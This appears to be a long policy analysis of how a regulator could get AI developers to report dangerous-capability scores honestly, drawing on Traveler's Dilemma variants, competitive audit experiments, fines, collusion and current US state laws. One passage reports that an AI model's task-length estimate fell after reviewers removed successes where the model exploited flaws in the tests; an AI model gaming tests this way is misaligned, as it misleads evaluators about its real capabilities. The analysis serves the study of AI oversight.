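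Dziubiński and Jahn (2023), in *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, solve the version with whole numbers. For a prize of 20, which corresponds to *B* = 10, each developer in equilibrium draws from the even numbers up to 18, from the odd numbers up to 19, or from a mixture of the two. In one of these equilibria, both developers are equally likely to report any whole number from 0 to 19. Each reports 9.5 on average, whether its model deserves a score of 20 or 60. The safer model receives the higher score 47.5 percent of the time and the two scores tie another 5 percent of the time, so the scores rank the models no better than chance.

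Raising *B* widens the range of reports without making them more informative. With *B* = 30, reports run from 0 to 59. Once *B* reaches 100, it is stable for both developers to report 100, as it is under the mirrored rule.

### Forgiving small differences

Another repair is to ignore small gaps between reports, as some schemes for deciding whom to audit do. Each developer would bear its own score, and the regulator would apply the bonus and penalty only if the reports differed by more than some margin.

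If one developer's model is at 20 and its rival's is at 60, the margin must be at least 40 points to avoid penalizing the first developer for reporting honestly. But with a margin of 40, the rival can hide all 60 points of danger by reporting 0, and still avoid the penalty when the first developer honestly reports 20. If both report 0, neither has a reason to report more, because a developer would have to report at least 41 to win the bonus, and *B* is only 10.

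A narrow margin protects fewer honest developers and still encourages developers to understate their risk. Suppose the regulator drops the bonus and fines any developer that reports more than 5 points below its rival, and the fine is too large to be worth risking. A developer whose rival reports 60 can report 55 without being fined. The rival can then report 50, and the reports fall to 0 in steps of 5. Without the margin, two developers with equally dangerous models could both keep reporting 60, since either would be fined for going even one point lower.

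If the regulator knew how much more dangerous one model was than the other, it could adjust for the difference before comparing the reports. But it would have to test the models itself to find that out.

### When an honest report is unusual

Electricity markets offer a close parallel. A market operator asks buyers how much power they will need tomorrow and schedules power plants to match. Koumpis, Kar and colleagues (2026) show in *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* that reported demand in three European countries persistently fell short of what people used. They attribute this to companies that both buy power and own generators. When such a company reports too little demand, it creates a shortage the next day, and its own generators can earn more.

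The operator cannot see what each participant actually needed, so Koumpis and colleagues propose a penalty that compares participants with one another. The operator forecasts the next day's shortfall twice, once with everyone's reports and once without one participant's. If including that participant's report makes the forecast worse, the participant pays a penalty. To avoid charging honest participants, the operator subtracts the penalty it would expect for an honest participant of average size, but an honest participant whose demand is far from the average can still have to pay.

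The number *μ* sets the strength of the penalty. Koumpis and colleagues prove that, apart from a term that shrinks as the market grows, a participant can gain at most *A*/*μ* by lying, and an honest participant pays at most *Cμ* on average. *A* depends on how much the participant's generators can earn, and *C* on how far its demand is from the average. Doubling *μ* therefore halves the first limit and doubles the second. The two limits are equal when *μ* is √(*A*/*C*), and no value of *μ* brings both to zero unless the participants are alike.

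The cost to honest participants can be small. In a simulated electricity market, a penalty strong enough to remove the gain from lying cost an honest participant at most about $25 an hour, or 0.5 percent of its usual earnings. Two features of electricity markets help keep this cost low. The operator learns the total amount of power used and can check the reports against it, and when there are many participants of similar size, their average is a good estimate for each one. A regulator with two developers has neither advantage. It gets no later measurement of the total danger, and if the two models' danger levels are 20 and 60, the average is 40, which is 20 points off for both.

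### Can a regulator compare real scores?

Even if developers are honest, comparing their scores is fair only if a 60 means the same thing at each company. Published results are far from meeting that condition. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, describes existing results as specific to one vendor, limited to one capability, or impossible to combine into a single profile.

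Companies use different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. These question sets are the only tests whose numerical results outsiders can easily compare across companies, and even they come in several versions.

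*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the reports for three models released in spring 2025. All three reports included some form of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model finds faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and its new model o3 scored 59 percent, the same as its older model o1. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. If two competitors had built these models, they would have tied on the easier version, but on the harder one, one company would have received a bonus and the other a penalty.

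A score can also mislead when it is reported without a useful comparison. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the results looked like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores on the six tests. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the rest, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

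The tools and effort that testers give a model matter at least as much as the questions. A harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep track of its work and retry failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute. Performance improved by up to 59 percent when the testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small units of text), and it was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as performance under a particular harness and budget, not as the most the model can do.

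Using the same setup for every model would make the comparison more even, but it could understate what some models can do. OpenAI distinguishes a controlled comparison, with the same tools and budget for every model, from an attempt to draw out the most each model can do. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long hacking tasks when its harness preserved the relevant context. A standard harness without that feature would make the model look less dangerous than it is. One score may not serve both purposes, because the mirrored rule requires a controlled comparison to decide who gets the bonus, while a regulator setting safeguards needs to know what a determined user could get out of the model.

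A company may test a different model from the one it sells. Developers sometimes test "helpful-only" variants, which they have not trained to refuse dangerous requests and which can reveal abilities that do not show in the public version. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) therefore records which variant and version each company tested, along with its tools and risk classification.

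Developers also classify risk differently. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, while Anthropic uses numbered safety levels. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves "high" for models that give an expert "meaningful uplift" toward a new chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. That developer prefers descriptions to numbers because they are more flexible while the science is still developing. This flexibility may be sensible within one company, but two companies can set different thresholds for the same word.

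*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) puts public evidence about ten models on a common scale, using seven measures that range from resistance to attacks to openness to auditors. Of the 70 resulting numbers, 13 are estimates, and the order of the models depends on the measure. According to the study, converting results to a common scale doesn't make the underlying tests equivalent. The study measures safety in general, not danger alone, but a regulator calculating a danger score from companies' existing reports would face the same problem.

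Reporting standards help with part of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists 28 things that a company should disclose about its chemical and biological tests, including the exact model version, the tools and the number of runs. Reed and colleagues applied 23 of them to the three reports from 2025 and found seven that no report met, even partly. None of the reports fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities. With complete reports, a regulator could see how two companies' tests differed, but not how many points the difference added to or took from their scores. To make that comparison possible, the companies would have to run the same tests. The Frontier Model Forum itself lists consistent testing protocols across models among the things that make an assessment valid.

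### True scores from weak tests

A developer can get a low score without lying by running an easy test, giving the model few tools and a small budget, and reporting the result accurately. In the British hacking test, a developer that stopped at 10 million tokens would have had an accurate score well below what the model could achieve with more. An audit that only checked the report against the company's records would find nothing wrong.

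The mirrored rule works well against this tactic if the models are equally dangerous. Suppose developers never misstate a result but can choose how thoroughly to test, so they can produce any score up to the true one. If both models' true score is 40 and *B* is 2, each developer wants to report one point more than the other, as before. But no honest test gives a score above 40, so the only equilibrium is for both developers to test fully and report 40.

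This success disappears when one model is more dangerous than the other. Suppose the true scores are 20 and 60. The safer developer cannot report more than 20, so its rival tests just hard enough to find 21 and win the bonus. The rival finishes with 81 points, compared with 42 for a full test, and the safer developer gets 77. This is the only pair of definite reports that neither developer would want to change, and it leads the regulator to treat a model with a true score of 60 as if it were a 21. The rule still helps, since both developers would prefer tests that found nothing if their reports were not compared, but it helps only up to the level of the safer model.

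Few developers could aim this precisely, and the ceiling is less firm than the example assumes, because tests can also overstate what a model can do. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a person would need. According to OpenAI, the first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. It fell to about 6 after reviewers removed successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tests. A developer that wanted the bonus could skip such a review and report the larger number without fabricating any results.

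*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Even developers that try hard to find dangers may therefore report too little risk, and a regulator would struggle to distinguish them from developers that make less effort.

Weak testing can also be reasonable, because if a model fails even easy tasks, there may be little point in an expensive study of the hard ones. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on good practice, says easy tests are acceptable as long as the developer is running the full ones by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. This approach makes sense for a company deciding whether it needs new safeguards, but less sense when a regulator ranks the results, because the ranking would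 compare scores from quick early checks with scores from months of work.

Some companies may have no score to report. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, another forum post, found that Amazon had done a little adversarial testing on its Nova models but had not shared the results, and that several other developers had apparently not tested for dangerous capabilities at all. If a regulator counted a missing score as 0, not testing would be the easiest honest way to report no danger. Counting it as 100 would give every developer a reason to run some test, but not a reason to make it thorough.

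A preference for not knowing can let serious problems persist while formal procedures appear to be in order. This happened in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, according to research cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). The research found that the way Japan governed the industry encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to document how they actively look for dangers, since a developer can have a record of compliance without having looked hard for them.

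### Do developers sometimes want to look dangerous?

All these examples assume that developers want low scores. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings of catastrophe also help to sell AI. Investors have put enormous sums into companies preparing to list their shares, and a technology that could end civilization sounds powerful enough to justify the price. Serazio thinks a warning can be sincere and also work as advertising, and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

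Anthropic is a plausible example of a company that looked more dangerous and didn't suffer for it. Critics often point to its model Claude Mythos, which has unusual hacking ability. Gary Marcus recalls in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic described the model as too dangerous to release, that the company's valuation then jumped, and that the model went on general sale with added safeguards two months later. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman accused Anthropic of marketing through fear, though he runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. The valuation could also have risen because the model was good, and the added safeguards could have made a dangerous model safe enough to sell.

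Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with no AI products to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Several researchers have left AI companies to warn about the danger, some giving up valuable shares. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the risk in 2013, before the company existed and while he had no job in technology.

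This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but Serazio had already allowed that they might be. A regulator using the mirrored rule needs to know whether a higher score would benefit the company, and a sincere company can benefit too. Neither writer offers much evidence about scores. A company can warn that AI in general may be catastrophic and still want a low score for the model it hopes to release next month, because a high score, unlike the general warning, might delay the release.

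Even a small benefit from looking dangerous would lead developers to overstate their danger. Suppose each point of reported danger brings a developer publicity worth a quarter of a point. With *B* = 0.9, two developers that got no publicity could both report the truth, since a developer that reported one point higher would lose 1 point and gain only 0.9. With publicity, it would gain 1.15 points and still lose only 1, so the reports climb to 100. To choose a safe bonus, a regulator would have to know how much publicity is worth to each company.

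Alexander also rejects the theory that large companies stress danger to bring in rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Whatever their motives, the mirrored rule would make this possible, because one company's report sets the burden for both. If a large developer lost one point for each point of accepted score and a small competitor lost three, the large one would want a higher score whenever its gain from the competitor's loss was more than a third of that loss.

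Companies may also be tempted to misreport in opposite directions. Suppose two models both have a correct risk score of 40, but one developer reports 100 to impress investors while the other reports 40. With *B* = 2, the mirrored rule accepts 100, gives the exaggerator 2 points in addition to its publicity, and gives the honest developer −2. Basu's original rule would accept 40 and penalize the exaggerator, but it would also reward a company that understated its risk by reporting 0.

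## How much auditing would make comparing reports work?

No rule based on the reports alone can guarantee the truth, so a regulator has to check at least some of them. Caffera and colleagues show that if the airline in the Traveler's Dilemma compares the claims to decide whom to inspect, honest claims are the only equilibrium, even when inspections are rare, seldom reach a conclusion and lead only to small fines. For AI developers reporting whole-number scores, the fines would have to be larger, and the scheme can backfire if one model is more dangerous than the other. The calculations for developers below are original.

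### Inspecting the highest claim

Basu's airline pays a bonus to the lower claimant and penalizes the higher one. The airline in this version does neither. It still pays every traveler the lowest claim, but it uses the comparison to choose whom to inspect:

1. The travelers write down their claims at the same time.
2. The airline decides by lottery whether to inspect anyone. The chance can be as small as it likes, as long as it is above zero.
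3. If it does inspect and all the claims match, it picks a traveler at random. If they differ, it picks someone who made the highest claim more than half the time.
4. Most inspections are inconclusive. Occasionally one shows whether the claim was true, and a traveler whose claim was false pays a small fine.

The inspection doesn't have to reveal the real price, and it can be very cheap. Caffera and colleagues suggest that the airline could look once more beside the carousel for the missing bag.

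Honesty is an equilibrium because a traveler can't gain by lying when everyone else tells the truth. Claiming more doesn't raise the payment, because the airline pays the lowest claim, and claiming less reduces it. Either lie also risks a fine.

The proof then rules out every other set of claims:

- Nobody claims less than the true price, because raising the claim to the truth removes the risk of a fine and can't reduce the payment.
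- If one traveler tells the truth, the others should too, since a higher claim would bring them a possible fine and no money.
- If everyone claims too much and one traveler claims the most, that traveler can match the lowest claim. The payment stays the same and the chance of an inspection falls.
- If several travelers tie for the highest claim, any of them can go slightly lower. This costs almost nothing and shifts inspections toward the others.

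The travelers undercut each other as they do in Basu's game, but they stop at the true price because an honest traveler has no fine to avoid. In Basu's game they continue down to the minimum because the bonus rewards every further step.

The airline still has to inspect some claims. If it never inspected travelers who all claimed $80, two people whose antiques cost $30 could safely claim $80 each. Caffera and colleagues prove that every claim above the lowest possible one must have some chance of being inspected. For developers, 100 is the only score that a regulator could safely leave unchecked. The scheme also needs at least two travelers, since one traveler facing a small chance of a small fine would claim the maximum.

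They also sketch a version without inspections, in which a traveler can confess that a shared claim is false and the other traveler pays a fine. But this version assumes that travelers like to confess when it costs them nothing, so it relies on a preference for honesty, as the decider and checker rule did.

### How large the fine has to be

Suppose a regulator reverses this scheme for danger scores. It accepts the higher of the two reports for both developers, as under the mirrored rule, but instead of applying a bonus or penalty *B*, it aims most of its audits at the lower report.

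Both models deserve a score of 40, but both developers report 10. The regulator has a 10 percent chance of auditing one of them, and an audit establishes the correct score half the time. When the reports match, each developer has a 5 percent chance of an audit and a 2.5 percent chance of a fine. When they differ, the developer with the lower report gets two thirds of the audits. A developer that raises its report to 11 therefore lowers its chances of an audit and a fine to 3.3 and 1.7 percent, even though 11 is also false, but its burden rises by 1 point.

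If the fine is 1,000 points, moving up to 11 cuts the developer's average fine from 25 points to 16.7, so it saves 8.3 points and loses 1. Its rival now has the lower report and an average fine of 33.3 points, which gives the rival a reason to move up too. The reports climb to 40, where neither developer has a fine left to avoid. If the fine is only 50 points, moving up to 11 saves 0.4 points and still loses 1, so the developers keep their false reports.

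The fine has to exceed 120 points, which is more than the heaviest possible burden. In general, it must be larger than

*d* / (*p* × *s* × (*t* − ½)),

where *d* is the size of one step on the scale, *p* is the chance that the regulator audits one of the pair, *s* is the chance that an audit settles the matter, and *t* is the share of audits that go to the lower report. The size of the lie doesn't appear in the formula, because the developers can abandon a lie one point at a time. A fine above 120 would therefore also break up two reports of 0 for models that deserved 100.

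Caffera and colleagues' proof covers only definite claims, but a liar might choose a number at random. If scores are whole numbers, randomizing doesn't create another equilibrium, because a developer who sometimes reports the lowest false number would do better to report a higher one in those cases, much as under the mirrored rule.

If the regulator chose whom to audit without comparing the reports, a developer could reduce its average fine only by telling the truth, not by raising a false report slightly. Moving from a false report of 10 to the true score of 40 adds 30 points of burden and removes a 2.5 percent chance of a fine, so the fine would have to exceed 1,200 points to make honesty worthwhile. If two developers reported 0 for models that deserved 100, it would have to exceed 4,000.

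A regulator that can't raise its fines can audit more often instead. The table shows how often it would have to audit one of the two developers to keep the two from both reporting 10.

| Fine | Two thirds of audits aimed at the lower report | Audits at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | More than 1.2% of the time | More than 12% |
| 200 points | More than 6% | More than 60% |
| 50 points | More than 24% | Even constant audits would not be enough |

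Some existing regulators audit at rates within this range. *Improving Audit Mechanisms for Environmental Information Disclosure Programs* (Oestreich 2012) reports that Ontario's environment ministry could do about 5,000 inspections a year for at least 125,000 facilities, a rate of at most about 4 percent. If each developer were audited at a 4 percent rate, the fine would have to exceed 150 points with targeted audits and 1,500 with random ones.

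These are minimums, and a sensible regulator would go well above them. With a fine of 121 points, each step up gains a developer less than a hundredth of a point. The students in the Virginia experiment stayed far from the equilibrium when the incentive to undercut was small, and there is little reason to expect developers to respond to an even smaller one.

The fine needed also depends on how finely developers can report risk. Caffera and colleagues can make the fine arbitrarily small because their travelers can always go slightly lower. If developers reported in tenths of a point, a fine above 12 would be enough. If they chose among five levels 25 points apart, they would give up 25 points with each step up, and the fine would have to exceed 3,000 to remove every shared lie. Random audits would need a fine of 4,000, so comparing the reports would hardly help.

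A finer scale helps only if auditors can detect small lies. Suppose they can prove a score false only when it is more than 10 points off. Two developers whose models deserve 40 could then safely agree on any score from 30 to 50, and both would prefer 30. That error may be acceptable, but reporting scores to one decimal place wouldn't reduce it, because its size would depend on the auditors' precision.

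### When the true scores differ

The main proof assumes that all the travelers know the same true price. Caffera and colleagues relax this assumption in an example with two travelers whose antiques may have cost slightly different amounts. Each price equals a common value or is *g* above or below it, and neither traveler knows what the other paid.

Honest claims can now be up to 2*g* apart. The airline therefore pays travelers their own claims if these differ by at most 2*g* and no inspection has found a lie. Otherwise, it pays both the lower claim. Two thirds of its inspections go to the higher claim. Caffera and colleagues prove that honesty is still the only equilibrium if *g* is small enough.

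How close the two models' true scores must be depends on the fine. In one step of the proof, a liar lowers its claim to match the other traveler's. This saves it at most a sixth of the fine times the chance that an inspection happens and settles the matter, and it can lose up to 2*g* in payment. In the developers' example, with a fine of 1,000 points, the saving is at most 8.3 points, so the step works only if the two models' true scores are never more than about 8 points apart. The limit is tighter if the liar is unsure what its rival will report. OpenAI's o3 got scores 15 points apart on two versions of the same virology test, so even identical models might not meet this condition.

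When the developers' true scores are further apart, targeted audits can fall mostly on the honest developer. Suppose the true scores are 20 and 60, the regulator accepts the higher report for both, and the safer developer reports 20. If its rival reports 21 instead of 60, the accepted score falls by 39 points, and two thirds of the audits go to the developer that told the truth. The rival has only a 1.7 percent chance of a fine, so the fine must exceed 2,340 points to keep it honest. With random audits, a fine above 1,600 points would be enough.

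An honest developer passes a reliable audit without a fine, whereas the mirrored rule would penalize it automatically. But the audit still takes staff time, may delay a release, and uses up inspections that could have caught the rival.

Oestreich's answer is to compare only similar firms. The agency groups them by what it can observe, such as their size, number of employees and products, then concentrates on the lowest reports in each group. An AI regulator could group models by the computing power used to train them, though two models of the same size may have had very different training data and safeguards.

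He also warns against aiming every audit at the lowest report. In his example, two firms have released the same amount of a toxic substance, but one reports 3 million liters and the other 9 million. Random auditing gives each firm a 4 percent chance of an audit. A proportional rule gives the lower reporter a 6 percent chance and the higher reporter 2 percent. An all-or-nothing rule gives the lower reporter 8 percent and the higher reporter zero.

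The all-or-nothing rule would reduce the necessary fine in the developers' example from 120 points to 40. But when firms can also choose how much to pollute, Oestreich's theory predicts higher emissions under this rule than under random audits. A firm that pollutes less and reports accurately can receive every audit, while a dirtier firm avoids them by reporting slightly more than its neighbor. The proportional rule leads to both more accurate reports and lower emissions. An AI regulator that wants developers to make their models safer should therefore audit the developer with the lower report more often, but not every time.

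### When both developers agree to lie

According to Caffera and colleagues, their scheme withstands collusion by any group that leaves out at least one player. That protection doesn't apply when there are only two developers, because any collusion would include both.

Suppose the developers from the first example report every year and agree to report 10 instead of 40. Each saves 30 points of burden a year. With a fine of 130 points, each pays an average of 3.25 points a year in fines, so the agreement is worth almost 27 points a year to each. Either could break it by reporting 11, but would gain less than a tenth of a point. If both would return to honest reports after either broke the agreement, it can last as long as they value next year's points at least 0.3 percent as much as this year's.

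With a fine of 1,000 points, the agreement is worth only 5 points a year to each developer, while breaking it gains a developer 7.3. For the agreement to hold, developers would have to value next year's points at 59 percent or more of this year's, which companies that expect to stay in business might easily do. The agreement stops being worth having only when the fine exceeds 1,200 points, the same fine that random audits would have needed in the first place. Targeted audits make it easy to stop developers from lying independently, but they are much less effective against a lasting agreement. A group of five or ten developers would be safer, because a single developer that stayed outside the agreement could spoil it for the rest.

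The regulator also has to keep its commitment to audit. If the scheme works, every report is honest and the audits never find anything, which makes them an obvious target for budget cuts. Caffera and colleagues note that cheap inspections help, because players who expect the planner to skip an expensive one have no reason to be honest. A serious test of an AI model can take specialists weeks, which makes it far more expensive than a second look at the baggage carousel.

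### Competitive audits in the laboratory

Economists call these schemes competitive audits, because each firm's chance of an audit depends on how its report compares with others'. Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee developed two of them and tested both in an experiment (*Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms*, 2011). According to Oestreich, the agency in their work has a fairly good idea of what each firm really emits and concentrates on the firms whose reports differ most from its estimate. The experiment varied the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty, and its results broadly matched the theory. Participants reported more than they did under random audits. The scheme might explain why most firms comply most of the time even where audits are rare and penalties low, which is a puzzle in the study of regulation.

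*Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants chose what they did as well as what they reported. The participants, 120 Purdue University students, played 25 rounds in fixed groups of five. In each round, they chose an output from 0 to 40, which earned them money but imposed a cost on the whole group. They then reported their output and paid a charge for every unit they reported. The computer inspected two students in each group and fined them if they had reported too little.

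Half the groups faced random inspections. The other half faced competitive inspections, in which the computer estimated each student's output to within 17 units and inspected the two students whose reports fell furthest below its estimates. Theory predicted that students would hide 21 units under random inspections and 8.9 under competitive ones.

Students in the competitive groups hid about a third as much as those in the random groups, and about half as much as the theory predicted. The difference grew with practice, because students under random inspections hid more each round and ended near the predicted 21 units, while the competitive groups stayed low throughout.

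The competitive inspections made the lies smaller but didn't make lying less common. In both kinds of group, between 70 and 90 percent of students underreported in a typical round. Nobody was honest in all 25 rounds, and 17 percent lied in every one. Students hid at least 90 percent of their output in more than a fifth of reports under random inspections, but rarely did so under competitive ones. A regulator that wants to know roughly how dangerous a model is would be much better off with many small lies than with a few enormous ones.

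Publicity had no measurable effect on how honestly students reported. Half the groups saw photographs of their other members and the real output and penalty of anyone the computer had inspected, while the other half saw neither. When students were asked afterwards what had influenced their reports, 30 percent rated financial penalties as extremely important and 7 percent said the same of social concerns. Publicity could matter more to companies, which have reputations to lose among customers and investors, but this experiment gives a regulator no reason to count on it.

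The computer in Cason and colleagues' experiment needed its own estimate of what each student had done. A regulator with equally good estimates of danger would have less need for developers' reports. Two later experiments did not use such estimates. In the laboratory test in *A Competitive Audit Selection Mechanism with Incomplete Information* (2019), the tax office chose whom to audit from declared incomes alone, and taxpayers complied significantly more than when everyone faced the same chance of an audit.

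The other experiment, Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà's *Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation* (2021), had 131 participants, mostly students, in France. Participants formed new groups of three in each of seven rounds and never met the same person twice. They chose an activity level from 0 to 100, which stood for pollution, and then reported a level. They lost 2.5 points for each unit they reported. An auditor checked one member of each group per round, and that person lost 3 points for each hidden unit. Under random audits, participants therefore lost an average of 1 point for hiding a unit and 2.5 for reporting it, so the best report was zero. Under competitive audits, a participant's chance of being audited fell as his or her report rose relative to the other two members' reports.

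Some groups also learned what the other members had actually done before they reported.

| Audits | Saw others' real activity? | Average real activity | Average report | Predicted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 89.7 | 25.2 | 0 |
| Competitive | No | 88.0 | 67.9 | 64 |
| Random | Yes | 90.3 | 27.3 | 0 |
| Competitive | Yes | 83.8 | 55.5 | 11 |

When participants had no information about the others, competitive audits raised the average report from 28 to 77 percent of the average real activity, with the same number of audits and the same penalty. This is the best evidence that comparing reports can make a small audit budget more effective.

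When participants had information about the others, the average report under competitive audits fell to 66 percent of real activity, but participants also polluted less. The theory predicts the drop in pollution, because a participant who visibly pollutes more prompts the others to report more, which makes an audit of that participant more likely. Similarly, developers that know how dangerous each other's models are might have a reason to make their own safer, but might also understate the remaining danger a little more.

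Participants did not collude on reports of zero, but they had little opportunity to because they changed partners every round. The Purdue students stayed together and saw each other's reports, yet they continued to hide little. Two companies would probably find it easier to collude than five students would.

The software also calculated the report that would cost each French participant least and set the slider there. This makes the honesty under random audits more impressive, because the slider started at zero and participants had to move it to report anything. But it also means the results under competitive audits are weak evidence of whether people could work out the best report for themselves.

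*Inter-firm Information and Competitive Audit Mechanisms* (2020), the study's registration, describes a plan to give some participants partial information: they would have seen the others' activity with an error of 10 units up or down half the time. The 2021 paper covers only full information and none, and leaves the cases in between to future research. AI developers have partial information about each other, since they can test a rival's public model but not its internal versions.

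The Purdue experiment audited 40 percent of participants in every round and the French experiment audited 33 percent. Each audit revealed the exact truth, so neither experiment tested rare or imperfect audits. The results support aiming audits at suspicious reports, but they don't support the claim that almost no auditing is enough.

### Lies that no audit can find

All these schemes assume that an audit has some chance of exposing a lie. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) examines the case where it has no chance. In the paper, an insurer covers a company that runs AI agents (programs that act on their own) and sets its terms based on the model the company says it uses. The company could name a reliable model and run a worse one. The insurer watches for failures that don't fit the named model and charges a penalty if it finds them.

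Chen proves that the smallest penalty that keeps a company honest is the gain from the lie divided by the chance of detecting it. If several kinds of company might tell the same lie, the penalty has to be at least the highest of their ratios. Developers who report 10 instead of 40 gain 30 points and have a 2.5 percent chance of being fined, so the necessary penalty is 1,200 points, the same as with random audits. Doubling the chance of detection would halve the penalty. As the chance approaches zero, the necessary penalty grows without limit, and no finite penalty can deter a profitable lie that is undetectable.

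Comparing reports still depends on audits that can prove a report false. In the developers' example, raising a report from 10 to 11 saves 8.3 points only because an audit can prove that 10 is false. If no audit can prove this, raising the report saves nothing, however large the fine, and the shared report of 10 is stable.

Developers can already produce such a report by running a deliberately weak test, because the company's records will support the low score. Chen lists three remedies for undetectable lies: improve verification, stop accepting the report, or tolerate the risk. For danger scores, the first would mean auditors testing the model themselves. The second could mean refusing any score from a test below a minimum budget, which would be cheaper but would only rule out the weak tests the regulator had thought of.

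Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games*, try to manage without an audit by penalizing changes between one report and the next. They have in mind households with solar panels, whose meters show only part of the electricity they use. In the simplest case, the meter reveals a household's full use with probability *p* in each of *T* rounds and otherwise shows nothing. A household that reports too little saves money at first, but once the meter shows the truth, it must raise its report and pay for the jump. Honesty is the best strategy if the penalty for each unit of change is at least

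(1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*) / (*p* − *p*(1 − *p*)^(*T* − 1)).

With a 10 percent chance of discovery and ten rounds, this comes to about 10.6 times the size of the change. It rises to 19 times with two rounds, because a household that will soon stop reporting has less to fear.

The method suits household electricity because use stays fairly constant, whereas danger scores do not. A developer whose honest score rose from 20 to 40 when it released a better model would owe about 213 points for reporting the increase, so it would do better to keep reporting 20. Wu and colleagues also find that a household that has lied once should repeat the lie until the meter exposes it. A developer that discovered an old mistake would have the same reason to leave it uncorrected.

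### Fines that keep developers away

If a regulator responded to all these problems by setting enormous fines, it could drive companies away, since they can often decide whether to take part, for instance by releasing a model only in other countries. Wu and colleagues look for the smallest effective penalty because they expect severe ones to discourage participation. Chen likewise notes that even when penalties are large enough to secure honesty, honest companies may not want to buy the insurance, so the insurer has to set premiums, charges and penalties together.

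In Caffera and colleagues' scheme, an honest traveler never pays a fine, so even a huge fine should not deter honest travelers. But if auditors make mistakes, it could. Suppose an honest developer with a true score of 40 keeps 60 points by taking part and could have 55 by staying out. It will take part only if it expects to lose less than 5 points to wrongful fines. As before, each developer has a 5 percent chance of an audit when the reports match, and an audit exposes a false report half the time.

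| Audits of honest reports that wrongly find a lie | Smallest effective fine, targeted audits | Smallest effective fine, random audits | Largest fine an honest developer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 120 | 1,333 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 5 | 120 | 2,000 | 500 |

If auditors wrongly condemn one honest report in five, random audits can't work, because any fine large enough to stop developers from lying also drives honest developers away. With targeted audits, fines from 120 to 500 points still work. This difference may be the best practical argument for comparing reports, since tests of AI models are imprecise enough that mistaken findings are likely.

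The advantage again depends on the models being alike. If they aren't, the safer model's developer has the lower honest report, so it gets most of the audits and most of the wrongful findings. With true scores of 20 and 60, a fine of 1,000 points and one wrongful finding in every 20 audits, the safer model's developer would lose an average of 3.3 points a year and its rival 1.7, even if both reported honestly. The safer model's developer would therefore have more reason to leave.

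## Who checks AI developers' risk reports now, and what have they found?

An authority that compares developers' reports to decide which to audit has to receive reports from several developers, check some of them and fine any developer that lied. The European Union comes closest to having such an authority. American states can punish false statements but have few ways of discovering them. The most revealing checks so far have come from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that sees only what companies agree to show it and can't fine anyone.

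### What the laws require

President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The main American reporting laws are state laws.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, summarize their assessment of those risks and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about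 catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can then sue over missing reports and false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

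Neither state requires a developer to hire an auditor, but Illinois will. Its similar law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require this.

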